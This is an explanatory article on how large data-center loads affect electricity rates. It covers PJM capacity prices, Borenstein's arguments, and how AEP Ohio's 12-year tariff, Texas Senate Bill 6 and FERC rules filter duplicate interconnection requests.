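New demand can lower rates because much of a utility's cost is fixed. According to ESIG's *Impacts of Large Loads on Electricity Rates*, other customers' rates tend to fall if a new customer brings in more revenue than it costs to serve. For example, suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year at an average of 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a data center starts buying 1 TWh a year at 8 cents. If 4 of those cents pay for the fuel to produce its electricity, the other 4 contribute $40 million a year toward the utility's remaining costs.

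| What the utility has to build | Effect on the utility's other customers | Change in their price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it has spare capacity | $40 million less to pay | Down 0.4 cents, or 3% |
| Equipment costing $70 million a year | $30 million more to pay | Up 0.3 cents, or 2% |
| The same equipment, but the data center never opens | $70 million more to pay | Up 0.7 cents, or 5% |

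A data center can help other customers even though it pays a much lower price than they do. But if the utility builds for a data center that never arrives, those customers can end up paying more than if it had, so duplicate requests matter to customers even outside PJM. A contract with minimum payments can reduce the loss if the utility signs it before building.

The Brattle Group, a consultancy, found a similar pattern in a fuller calculation that modeled one very large new customer in dozens of scenarios across four US power markets. Roberts (2026), in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, reports that the customer lowered everyone else's rates by around 6 percent in the best case and raised them by roughly 9 percent in the worst. The type of power market affected the result, but it depended mainly on whether the grid had spare capacity, whether the customer used as much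 power as promised, and what the rules required the customer to pay.

Brattle's range covers possible outcomes for one customer, not the effect data centers have had on rates so far. Its worst case is slightly below Borenstein's 10 to 20 percent for PJM, but PJM has many large new customers.

PJM had spare capacity until recently. In the auction for 2024/25, it bought enough for a 20.4 percent reserve when it needed 17.7 percent, and the price was $28.92 per megawatt-day. For 2028/29, it bought enough for only 14.7 percent against a target of 20 percent. Data centers might once have lowered other customers' bills by sharing the region's fixed costs, but now every additional megawatt is expensive. A new customer can still reduce what others pay for existing wires, but in a shortage this saving is likely to be much smaller than the increase in energy and capacity prices.

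### Borenstein's view in November

In his Energy Institute Blog post of November 30, 2026, Borenstein wrote that he still agreed other customers needed protection, but that many conversations over the previous year had shown him how complicated it was to protect them. He did not repeat or revise his estimate of 2 to 3 cents. As evidence that data centers had raised wholesale prices in the Mid-Atlantic, he linked to the Utility Dive article with the monitor's figure of about 1 cent.

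Borenstein identified four policy goals. Data centers should not raise other customers' rates through the cost of new grid equipment, drive up wholesale prices or make the power supply less reliable. They should also meet their financial obligations even if they go bankrupt, change strategy or move elsewhere.

Borenstein thinks making a data center pay for grid equipment is straightforward only when nobody else will ever use the equipment. A new substation might also serve other customers, now or later. A data center might not need a new line because an existing one has spare capacity, but it then uses capacity that somebody else would have needed. When power plants raise similar problems, grid operators usually spread the cost over everyone.

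Borenstein argued that the popular proposal to make data centers pay for their own electricity wouldn't protect other customers from higher wholesale prices, because data centers already pay for it and doing so doesn't change the balance between supply and demand. In the earlier auction example, the data centers could pay their full $183 million share and other customers would still owe an extra $7.3 billion. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from such increases. Joseph Bowring, the head of Monitoring Analytics, says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

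Borenstein also questioned whether data centers should owe other customers anything for raising the market price. He pointed out that nobody expects natural gas exporters to compensate American gas users for higher prices, or oil and gas frackers to compensate older producers for lower prices. Economists usually treat such price changes as transfers between buyers and sellers, which in his words "annoy one side of the market and delight the other side". Higher prices also encourage companies to produce more, which is normally a reason for governments not to interfere.

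This comparison is weaker for PJM's capacity market. Households can't postpone buying electricity or easily switch to something else. PJM buys capacity on their behalf to meet a forecast, so they can pay for demand that never appears, unlike when a real buyer bids up the price of beef. The high prices have also produced very little new supply so far. Borenstein allowed that data centers might be a special case because of how fast and how much they are growing, but also mentioned populism and fear of AI as possible reasons for treating them differently.

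If policymakers do want to prevent the price increase, Borenstein thinks it makes more sense to require data centers to bring new supply to match their demand. In the auction example, adding 2 GW of data centers along with 2 GW of new plants would leave the price at $50. But he said this is also complicated, partly because extra demand affects prices only slightly in most hours.

The supply also has to be new. Amazon planned to power a data center directly from an existing nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and participants in the Columbia discussions said such a deal would leave less power for everyone else. FERC rejected the arrangement. Even a newly built plant might not add to supply if its owner would have built it anyway, or if it used a turbine that another power company was waiting for.

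Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to take data centers out of the main capacity auction. Those that couldn't bring their own power plants would buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. An inflated data center forecast would then no longer raise what other customers pay for capacity. They could still pay more for energy once the data centers were running, unless the new plants produced enough power at the right times.

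## How fees, deposits and long contracts filter requests

Inflated forecasts do less harm if utilities remove weak requests before planning how much power to supply. AEP Ohio's queue of data center requests fell from more than 30 GW to 5.6 GW once developers had to sign contracts of up to 12 years. Texas relied more on disclosure and proof that developers had land. In August 2026, its governor paused all new approvals.

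### What each requirement removes

Utilities usually set these requirements in a large-load tariff, their published terms for very large customers. Martucci (2026) reports in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* that the number of active and proposed tariffs has risen sharply since early 2025.

A tariff can require developers to provide evidence, money or both. A serious developer can usually provide evidence at little cost, but so can one that files duplicate requests, since it can take options on land in five places and prove that it controls each site. Money is a better test of intent if the developer loses it by withdrawing a request.

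| Requirement | What it mainly removes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of land | Ideas without a site | Duplicates with an option on each site |
| Proof of finance | Developers without backers | Duplicates from wealthy companies |
| Disclosure of similar requests | Nothing directly, but planners can discount what developers disclose | Duplicates in other states, or ones the developer hides |
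| Application or study fee | Price inquiries and casual filings | Any request worth more than the fee |
| Refundable deposit | Developers short of cash | Duplicates withdrawn in time for a refund |
| Deposit lost on withdrawal | Many duplicates and long shots | Duplicates from companies that can afford the loss |
| Minimum payments and exit fees | Most duplicates, once the developer has to sign | Duplicates that have not reached a contract |
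| Study in batches | Nothing directly, but all developers face the same deadline | Any request that meets the entry conditions |

A developer owes no minimum payments or exit fees until it signs a contract, so it can keep duplicate requests open until then. Suppose it has applied in Ohio and Indiana for the same data center. If both utilities send contracts in the same month, it can sign the better one and withdraw the other request. If the Ohio contract comes a year earlier and the developer has 60 days to sign, it has to decide without knowing what Indiana will offer. A signing deadline can therefore remove a duplicate much sooner than the contract terms alone would.

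Batch studies also require every developer in the batch to be ready by the same deadline. Virginia's governor's office asked state regulators in July 2026 to switch to batch studies for large loads, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*.

### The Ohio terms

AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023 while it studied whether its transmission lines could carry the extra load. Developers could still join a queue without signing anything. By May 2024, more than 50 customers had requested over 30 GW at about 90 sites. That month, the company asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio for special terms for data centers.

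Two groups of companies and other parties then negotiated rival settlements. On July 9, 2025, the commission adopted the one that AEP Ohio had reached with the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate, Walmart and others (PUCO, 2025). The details below come mainly from the commission's order, which Walmart (2025) attached to a filing in a Florida rate case.

The tariff covers new data centers above 25 MW and expansions of more than 25 MW. AEP Ohio adds up the loads of smaller buildings at one location, so a developer can't avoid the terms by dividing a 100 MW campus into five 20 MW buildings. Mobile data centers, which can leave more easily, come under the tariff above 1 MW, according to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*. Customers who had already signed keep their old terms unless they expand by more than 25 MW.

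To get a study, a developer must own, lease or have an option on the site, and must specify its location and final load. The developer then has 45 days to pay a fee of $10,000 to $100,000 or it loses its place. After the study, AEP Ohio sends two contracts, which the developer has 60 days to sign. One requires the developer to pay the full cost of the equipment built for it if it cancels the project, or delays it by more than a year, before the power is due. The other sets the long-term commitment. Once the developer has signed, AEP Ohio includes the data center in the forecast it sends to PJM.

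The long-term contract begins with a ramp of up to four years, during which the contracted power must be at least 50, 65, 80 and then 90 percent of the full amount. The contract then runs for another eight years. Each month, the customer pays for at least 85 percent of its highest demand in the previous 11 months, or for a minimum that depends on the contract, whichever is larger.

For sites between 25 and 75 MW, the contract minimum is 15 MW plus 85 percent of the power above 25 MW. For larger sites, it is 57.5 MW plus all the power above 75 MW, capped at 85 percent of the site's total power.

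| Contracted power | Minimum demand | Share of contract |
|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 15 MW | 60% |
| 50 MW | 36.25 MW | 73% |
| 75 MW | 57.5 MW | 77% |
| 100 MW | 82.5 MW | 83% |
| 200 MW | 170 MW | 85% |

AEP, the parent company, describes this as a sliding scale that gives small and mid-sized data centers more flexibility. The order applies the 85 percent minimum to demand, measured in megawatts, although AEP's announcement says customers must pay for 85 percent of the energy they sign up for, and Utility Dive uses similar wording. A data center that runs for only half the year still pays for its share of the wires, but the minimum doesn't make it buy electricity it never used. The previous tariff's minimum was 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys.

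A customer can leave early only after five years at full contract size, and must then pay an exit fee equal to three years of minimum charges. Customers with a credit rating below A- from S&P or A3 from Moody's must also provide security worth half of the minimum charges over the whole contract, as cash, a bank's letter of credit or a parent company's guarantee. Vorys mentions a second test, which requires the customer to hold more than ten times the required security in cash or similar assets. Utility Dive reported that the commission changed one part of the settlement to let a financial sponsor provide the security if it also signed the contract.

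Developers can't profit by reserving power and reselling it. A customer may ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to a quarter of its contracted power to another data center, but both companies must state in writing that no money changed hands beyond the cost of the transfer.

Kentucky Power, another AEP company, proposed a 20-year contract with five years' notice and a minimum of 90 percent of the customer's highest demand, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission. The utility asked for security worth 24 times the customer's highest monthly bill, excluding fuel, or about two years of bills. A customer without a strong credit rating could have to provide more security in Ohio, even though the contract there is shorter.

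### What a 100 MW site commits to

The example below applies the Ohio terms to a 100 MW data center with a four-year ramp. It uses an invented demand charge of $10 per kilowatt per month and assumes that the schedule of minimums applies to each year's contracted power.

| Year | Contracted power | Minimum demand | Minimum charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 MW | 36.25 MW | $4.4 million |
| 2 | 65 MW | 49 MW | $5.9 million |
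| 3 | 80 MW | 62.5 MW | $7.5 million |
| 4 | 90 MW | 72.5 MW | $8.7 million |
| 5 to 12, each | 100 MW | 82.5 MW | $9.9 million |
| Total for 12 years | | | $105.6 million |

If the data center draws its full 100 MW in any month, its minimum rises to 85 MW for the next 11 months.

The exit option is worth very little, so the customer is effectively committed for the full term. The customer can first leave at the end of year nine, after paying about $76 million in minimum charges. The $29.7 million exit fee brings the total to $105.6 million, the same as staying for all 12 years. Leaving later costs more than staying.

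A duplicate request becomes very expensive once the developer signs. Before signing, a developer has risked a study fee of at most $100,000 and the cost of controlling the land. If it signs for a second site that it doesn't intend to use, it owes either the cost of the equipment built for it or, once service begins, up to $105.6 million. A customer without a strong credit rating would also have to provide $52.8 million in security at signing.

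### Which decision Borenstein meant

According to Broadband Breakfast's paraphrase, Borenstein told the Aspen forum that Ohio regulators had "recently" approved a settlement under which large customers commit to 12-year contracts before a utility invests in equipment for them. He probably meant the July 2025 decision, which fits that description closely but was already 13 months old.

According to the same account, Google was the first company to accept the terms. But Google had signed the rival settlement, along with Microsoft and Amazon's data center subsidiary. In *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), the Ohio Consumers' Counsel also lists Meta among the opponents and argues that their alternative would have shifted more costs onto households.

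Google may still have been the first to sign a contract after losing the case, which would be consistent with what Borenstein reportedly said. But Broadband Breakfast's article is the only support for the claim.

The two sides mainly disagreed about who had to commit and how much it would cost to leave. Both versions had terms of up to 12 years, but the technology companies' version let a customer leave after year five by paying one year's charges. It applied to new loads above 50 MW in any industry, and only where AEP Ohio could prove that transmission capacity was short.

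### From 30 GW to 5.6 GW

When AEP Ohio asked the developers in its queue to pay for an engineering study, projects totaling about 13 GW agreed, according to Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). More developers dropped out after the company presented its service plans and financial terms. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reported that data centers totaling 5,642 MW had signed contracts by February 2026. The 13 GW figure often cited in discussions of the tariff therefore includes projects that later dropped out.

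Zach Miller, who manages data center connections for AEP Ohio, told Tomich that the rules were meant to separate real projects from "tire kickers" (*Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, 2026). The two stages of the decline give some indication of how well the rules did this.

Developers dropped about 17 GW of requests before paying for a study. A $100,000 fee is tiny compared with the cost of a large data center, so it is unlikely to have driven away a sound project by itself. Some developers may have had no land, and others may have been put off by the 12-year commitment. AEP Ohio's pause had also lasted more than two years, long enough for a developer with a real tenant to start building elsewhere. That developer's request would have been real when it was filed but no longer needed by the time AEP Ohio asked for money.

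Developers withdrew the other 7.4 GW after paying for studies. They had also shown that they controlled their sites, so this group probably included a higher share of sound projects. The developers could have dropped out because the power would come too late, because they couldn't provide the security or because another utility made a better offer. AEP Ohio's totals don't separate these reasons, so they don't show how many real projects the state lost.

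The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, argues in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that the tariff risks driving investment to other states. Developers still signed contracts for 5.6 GW, so the terms didn't stop large projects altogether, but that total doesn't measure how many developers would have signed easier contracts.

Other critics think AEP Ohio still counts too much demand. After the company cut its forecast to 13 GW, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association said the forecast was at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. The association objected to counting all the demand customers would have to pay for under the tariff as demand they were certain to use. Its energy group had signed the losing settlement, but the distinction between demand paid for and demand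 used is important. A customer with a 100 MW contract might pay for 82.5 MW and draw only 50. The minimum payment protects other customers from some of the cost of the wires, but if AEP Ohio's forecast includes the full minimum, PJM could still buy too much generating capacity.

The tariff also covers only part of the data center power AEP Ohio has under contract. New Project Media puts the total at nearly 18 GW, so customers seem to have signed for about 12 GW on earlier terms. The new rules will not apply to most of those projects if they fail.

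### Texas asks for disclosure

Senate Bill 6, which Texas lawmakers passed in May 2025, directs the state's utility commission to write standards for large loads. A developer must show that it controls the site, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and commit money toward the transmission equipment the project needs.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* also defines duplicate requests more precisely than most discussions do. It requires a customer to disclose whether it is pursuing a "substantially similar" request in the state that, if approved, would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. Two similar requests therefore don't count as duplicates if the developer plans to build both. The customer may leave out or disguise sensitive details, and the utility can share the information only with the commission and ERCOT.

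Developers may still file duplicate requests if they disclose them, so the value of the disclosures depends on how ERCOT uses them. ERCOT can obtain disclosures from different utilities, so it could match duplicate requests and count each pair once, provided the disguised versions still contain enough detail.

The financial terms are weaker than Ohio's. If a developer provides security at a set amount per megawatt and later withdraws, the law requires a refund minus anything the developer owes.

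Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026) describes the draft standards that the commission published in March 2026. The draft could unexpectedly make it harder for developers to get tax breaks, according to National Law Review's *The “But For” Dilemma* (2026). A company usually has to show that it wouldn't build the project without the incentive, which is harder to argue if it has already secured the land and committed money to the grid connection. In September 2026, the commission adopted final rules that DiGangi's report for Utility Dive called softened.

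### The first batch and the governor's pause

ERCOT designed its old process for a queue of 40 to 50 projects, according to ABC13. On June 18, 2026, the commission approved the rules for Batch Zero. *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* (Webb, 2026) reported that the commission also reduced the proposed nonrefundable fees. Like the refunds in Senate Bill 6, the reduction left developers with less money at risk.

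ERCOT planned to tell developers in August whether they were in the batch, and to publish a final transmission plan in the fall of 2027. Utility Dive reported that applications for the next batch would open in the summer of 2027. Developers who agree to let ERCOT reduce their power use when local lines are full can connect by a separate route.

Governor Greg Abbott interrupted this schedule on August 3, 2026, when he ordered ERCOT and the commission to stop approving data center connections until they had audited the projects in the queue, and to refuse any that failed. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) reports that the audit covers power and water use, cooling, tax breaks, effects on local communities and who owns the facility. Abbott justified the audit by pointing to companies that had not complied with a state survey of water and power use.

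The audit wasn't mainly a search for duplicates, but the ownership answers could help ERCOT find requests that share a parent company.

The order was also political. Abbott was running for reelection, and a Fox News poll had just put him one point ahead of his opponent (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the order "another Band-Aid". Some companies, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara, responded by promising to meet the governor's standards (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*).

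The pause could delay about 300 large data centers, but it doesn't cover many others in the queue, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

A general pause is a poor way to remove weak requests because it does the most harm to developers who are nearly ready, such as the owners of the 17 sites that had completed every other step to draw power. A speculator with no land or tenant loses almost nothing, because ERCOT wasn't about to approve its project anyway. A long enough pause could also increase duplicate requests by giving serious developers a reason to apply in other states.

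ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). In mid-September it was still preparing to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

### FERC and PJM

On the day Texas approved Batch Zero, FERC concluded that most grid operators' rules for connecting large loads were inadequate and told the operators to write better ones for their own regions, according to Utility Dive. FERC did not specify which deposits or contracts developers would face. Arushi Sharma Frank, an energy consultant, said the agency had "punted the market design decision", though she thought a regional approach was unavoidable.

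According to Borenstein, FERC has been pressing PJM to secure long contracts. PJM can't easily do this because it doesn't sell electricity to data centers, and the utilities that sell it to them need state regulators to approve their terms. Texas has a simpler arrangement, with one state commission overseeing both ERCOT and most of the utilities.

PJM controls its own forecast, so it could decline to count a data center until the customer had signed a long contract. That would give every utility in the region a reason to ask for one. But PJM would learn about real projects later and have less time to find power for them.

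PJM has also proposed changing how it handles requests from both customers and power plants. In a December 1 opinion article, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026), John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association calls the proposal a "mega queue" and says it would slow down new power plants as well as new customers. His group represents companies that want to connect and buy power quickly.

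A single queue could help a region short of supply, because PJM could study new demand together with the plants meant to serve it. But Miller's concern is plausible, because if a data center and a power plant depend on the same study, a developer that withdraws a duplicate request could force PJM to redo the work for the plant too. A single queue would therefore need stricter entry conditions than two separate ones.

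### How strong the evidence is

BloombergNEF compared policies in 17 markets in a November 2026 report for Bloomberg Philanthropies. It found that markets are increasingly requiring both financial commitments and proof of a project's maturity. Maturity requirements are simple and place little burden on serious developers, but there is minimal evidence that strict ones speed up connections. BloombergNEF found stronger evidence for financial commitments, citing Ohio, where requests fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. It found no evidence yet that Batch Zero had helped.

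The Ohio figures are evidence that financial terms can shorten a queue quickly, but not that the remaining data centers will connect sooner. The case for the tariff is still better than it was when the queue was 13 GW, because the remaining developers have now signed contracts that would be expensive to break.

Officials' estimates suggest that the Texas maturity test lets many doubtful projects through. Webb reported in August that officials thought up to 200 GW could qualify for Batch Zero, but that developers would most likely build only 65 GW by 2032. Developers may therefore not build about two-thirds of the qualifying capacity by then, though some of it may come later.

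Some countries rank projects instead of only setting a minimum standard. Singapore requires data centers to serve national strategic goals, Spain ranks requests by sustainability, and German grid operators give more weight to readiness, according to BloombergNEF. None of the three considers how much a developer would pay, although the French utility EDF does when it offers sites. Ranking can help when there isn't enough power for all the sound projects, but it doesn't show whether a highly ranked project is a duplicate.

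### Who can afford to commit

Borenstein noted that companies with large balance sheets can bear the risk of a long contract more easily than smaller developers can, and he thought that accepting the Ohio terms might give Google an advantage over competitors. Under the Ohio tariff, a developer without a strong credit rating has to provide $52.8 million in security in the 100 MW example, while a highly rated company with enough cash provides none for an identical project.

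That amount wouldn't stop every small developer. At the construction costs Shane Greenstein gave at Aspen, a 100 MW building costs about $1.3 billion to $2.7 billion before any servers, so the security is 2 to 4 percent of that cost. A developer with a signed tenant and a construction loan could probably arrange it.

A developer with a good site but no tenant is a harder case. A technology company may not sign a lease until the site has a firm promise of power, and the utility won't promise power until somebody signs a contract. A company such as Google can avoid this problem because it is both the developer and the tenant. A small developer needs a sponsor to provide the security and sign the contract, and the most likely sponsor is the large company it hoped to have as a tenant. The developer may then have to accept a lower rent or sell the site.

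A company with many data centers can also spread its risk. If it signs ten contracts and one project fails, it can move the work to the other nine sites and pay the minimum charge on the empty one. A developer whose only project fails may go bankrupt. Ohio's sliding scale doesn't solve this problem because it favors small sites regardless of who builds them, so a hyperscaler building a 50 MW data center gets the same discount as a small developer.

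Some evidence suggests that hyperscalers don't benefit. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the Ohio terms. They presumably wouldn't have done so if they expected to gain more from weaker competition than they lost on their own contracts. Their alternative would also have been easier on small developers in one respect, because it required the extra security only from sites of 75 MW or more. But a company can dislike a cost and still benefit if the same cost hurts its rivals more.

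A filter that depends on wealth can also miss duplicate requests from the wealthiest companies. At the costs Greenstein gave, a 100 MW AI data center has to earn roughly $0.8 billion to $2.5 billion a year to break even. The minimum charge in the example is about $10 million a year, which is at most around 1 percent of that revenue. A hyperscaler might reasonably sign for an extra site as insurance against delays elsewhere, and that request could remain even if the same terms forced a small developer to drop its only project.

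If a utility's terms become too strict, the largest companies can consider building their own power plants, an option most small developers don't have. Amazon is developing a 7.6 GW gas-powered data center in West Texas without a grid connection, according to a report cited in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026).

### Utilities' interests and bankrupt customers

Utilities don't always want a short queue. An investor-owned utility earns a regulated return on what it invests in new equipment. If its shareholders invest $200 million in substations and regulators allow a 10 percent return, the utility makes $20 million a year at first. This gives it a reason to believe forecasts that justify building. Pomerantz, who campaigns for utility reform, expects investor-owned utilities to be at least as resistant as data center developers to policies that threaten these profits.

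AEP Ohio's behavior doesn't fit the simplest version of that argument, because the company proposed the tariff itself and at first asked for a higher minimum of 90 percent. But its interest in filtering requests is compatible with its interest in building. It told regulators that long commitments would help justify the cost of new transmission, and that spending is much easier to defend with a signed contract than with an application. The contract terms may therefore protect customers better against a data center that never opens than against a utility that builds more than the data center needs.

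The contracts also depend on customers being able to pay, which is one reason Borenstein listed bankruptcy among the problems regulators need to solve. Suppose the customer in the 100 MW example goes bankrupt at the end of year four. It still owes $79.2 million in minimum charges. If AEP Ohio holds the full $52.8 million in security, $26.4 million remains uncovered. If the customer had a strong credit rating when it signed and provided no security, the whole $79.2 million is at risk. A credit rating from 2026 is also a poor predictor of whether a company can pay in 2037.

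If demand for AI fell sharply, AEP Ohio could lose several data centers at once and would struggle to find other users for their substations. The security would cover part of the loss at each site, but the company couldn't count on new customers to cover the rest.

Even a customer that pays its contract in full may leave before the equipment is paid off. If a utility recovers the cost of a line evenly over 40 years, it will have recovered 30 percent by the end of a 12-year contract. A 20-year contract like Kentucky Power's would raise that to 50 percent, but smaller developers would find it harder to accept.
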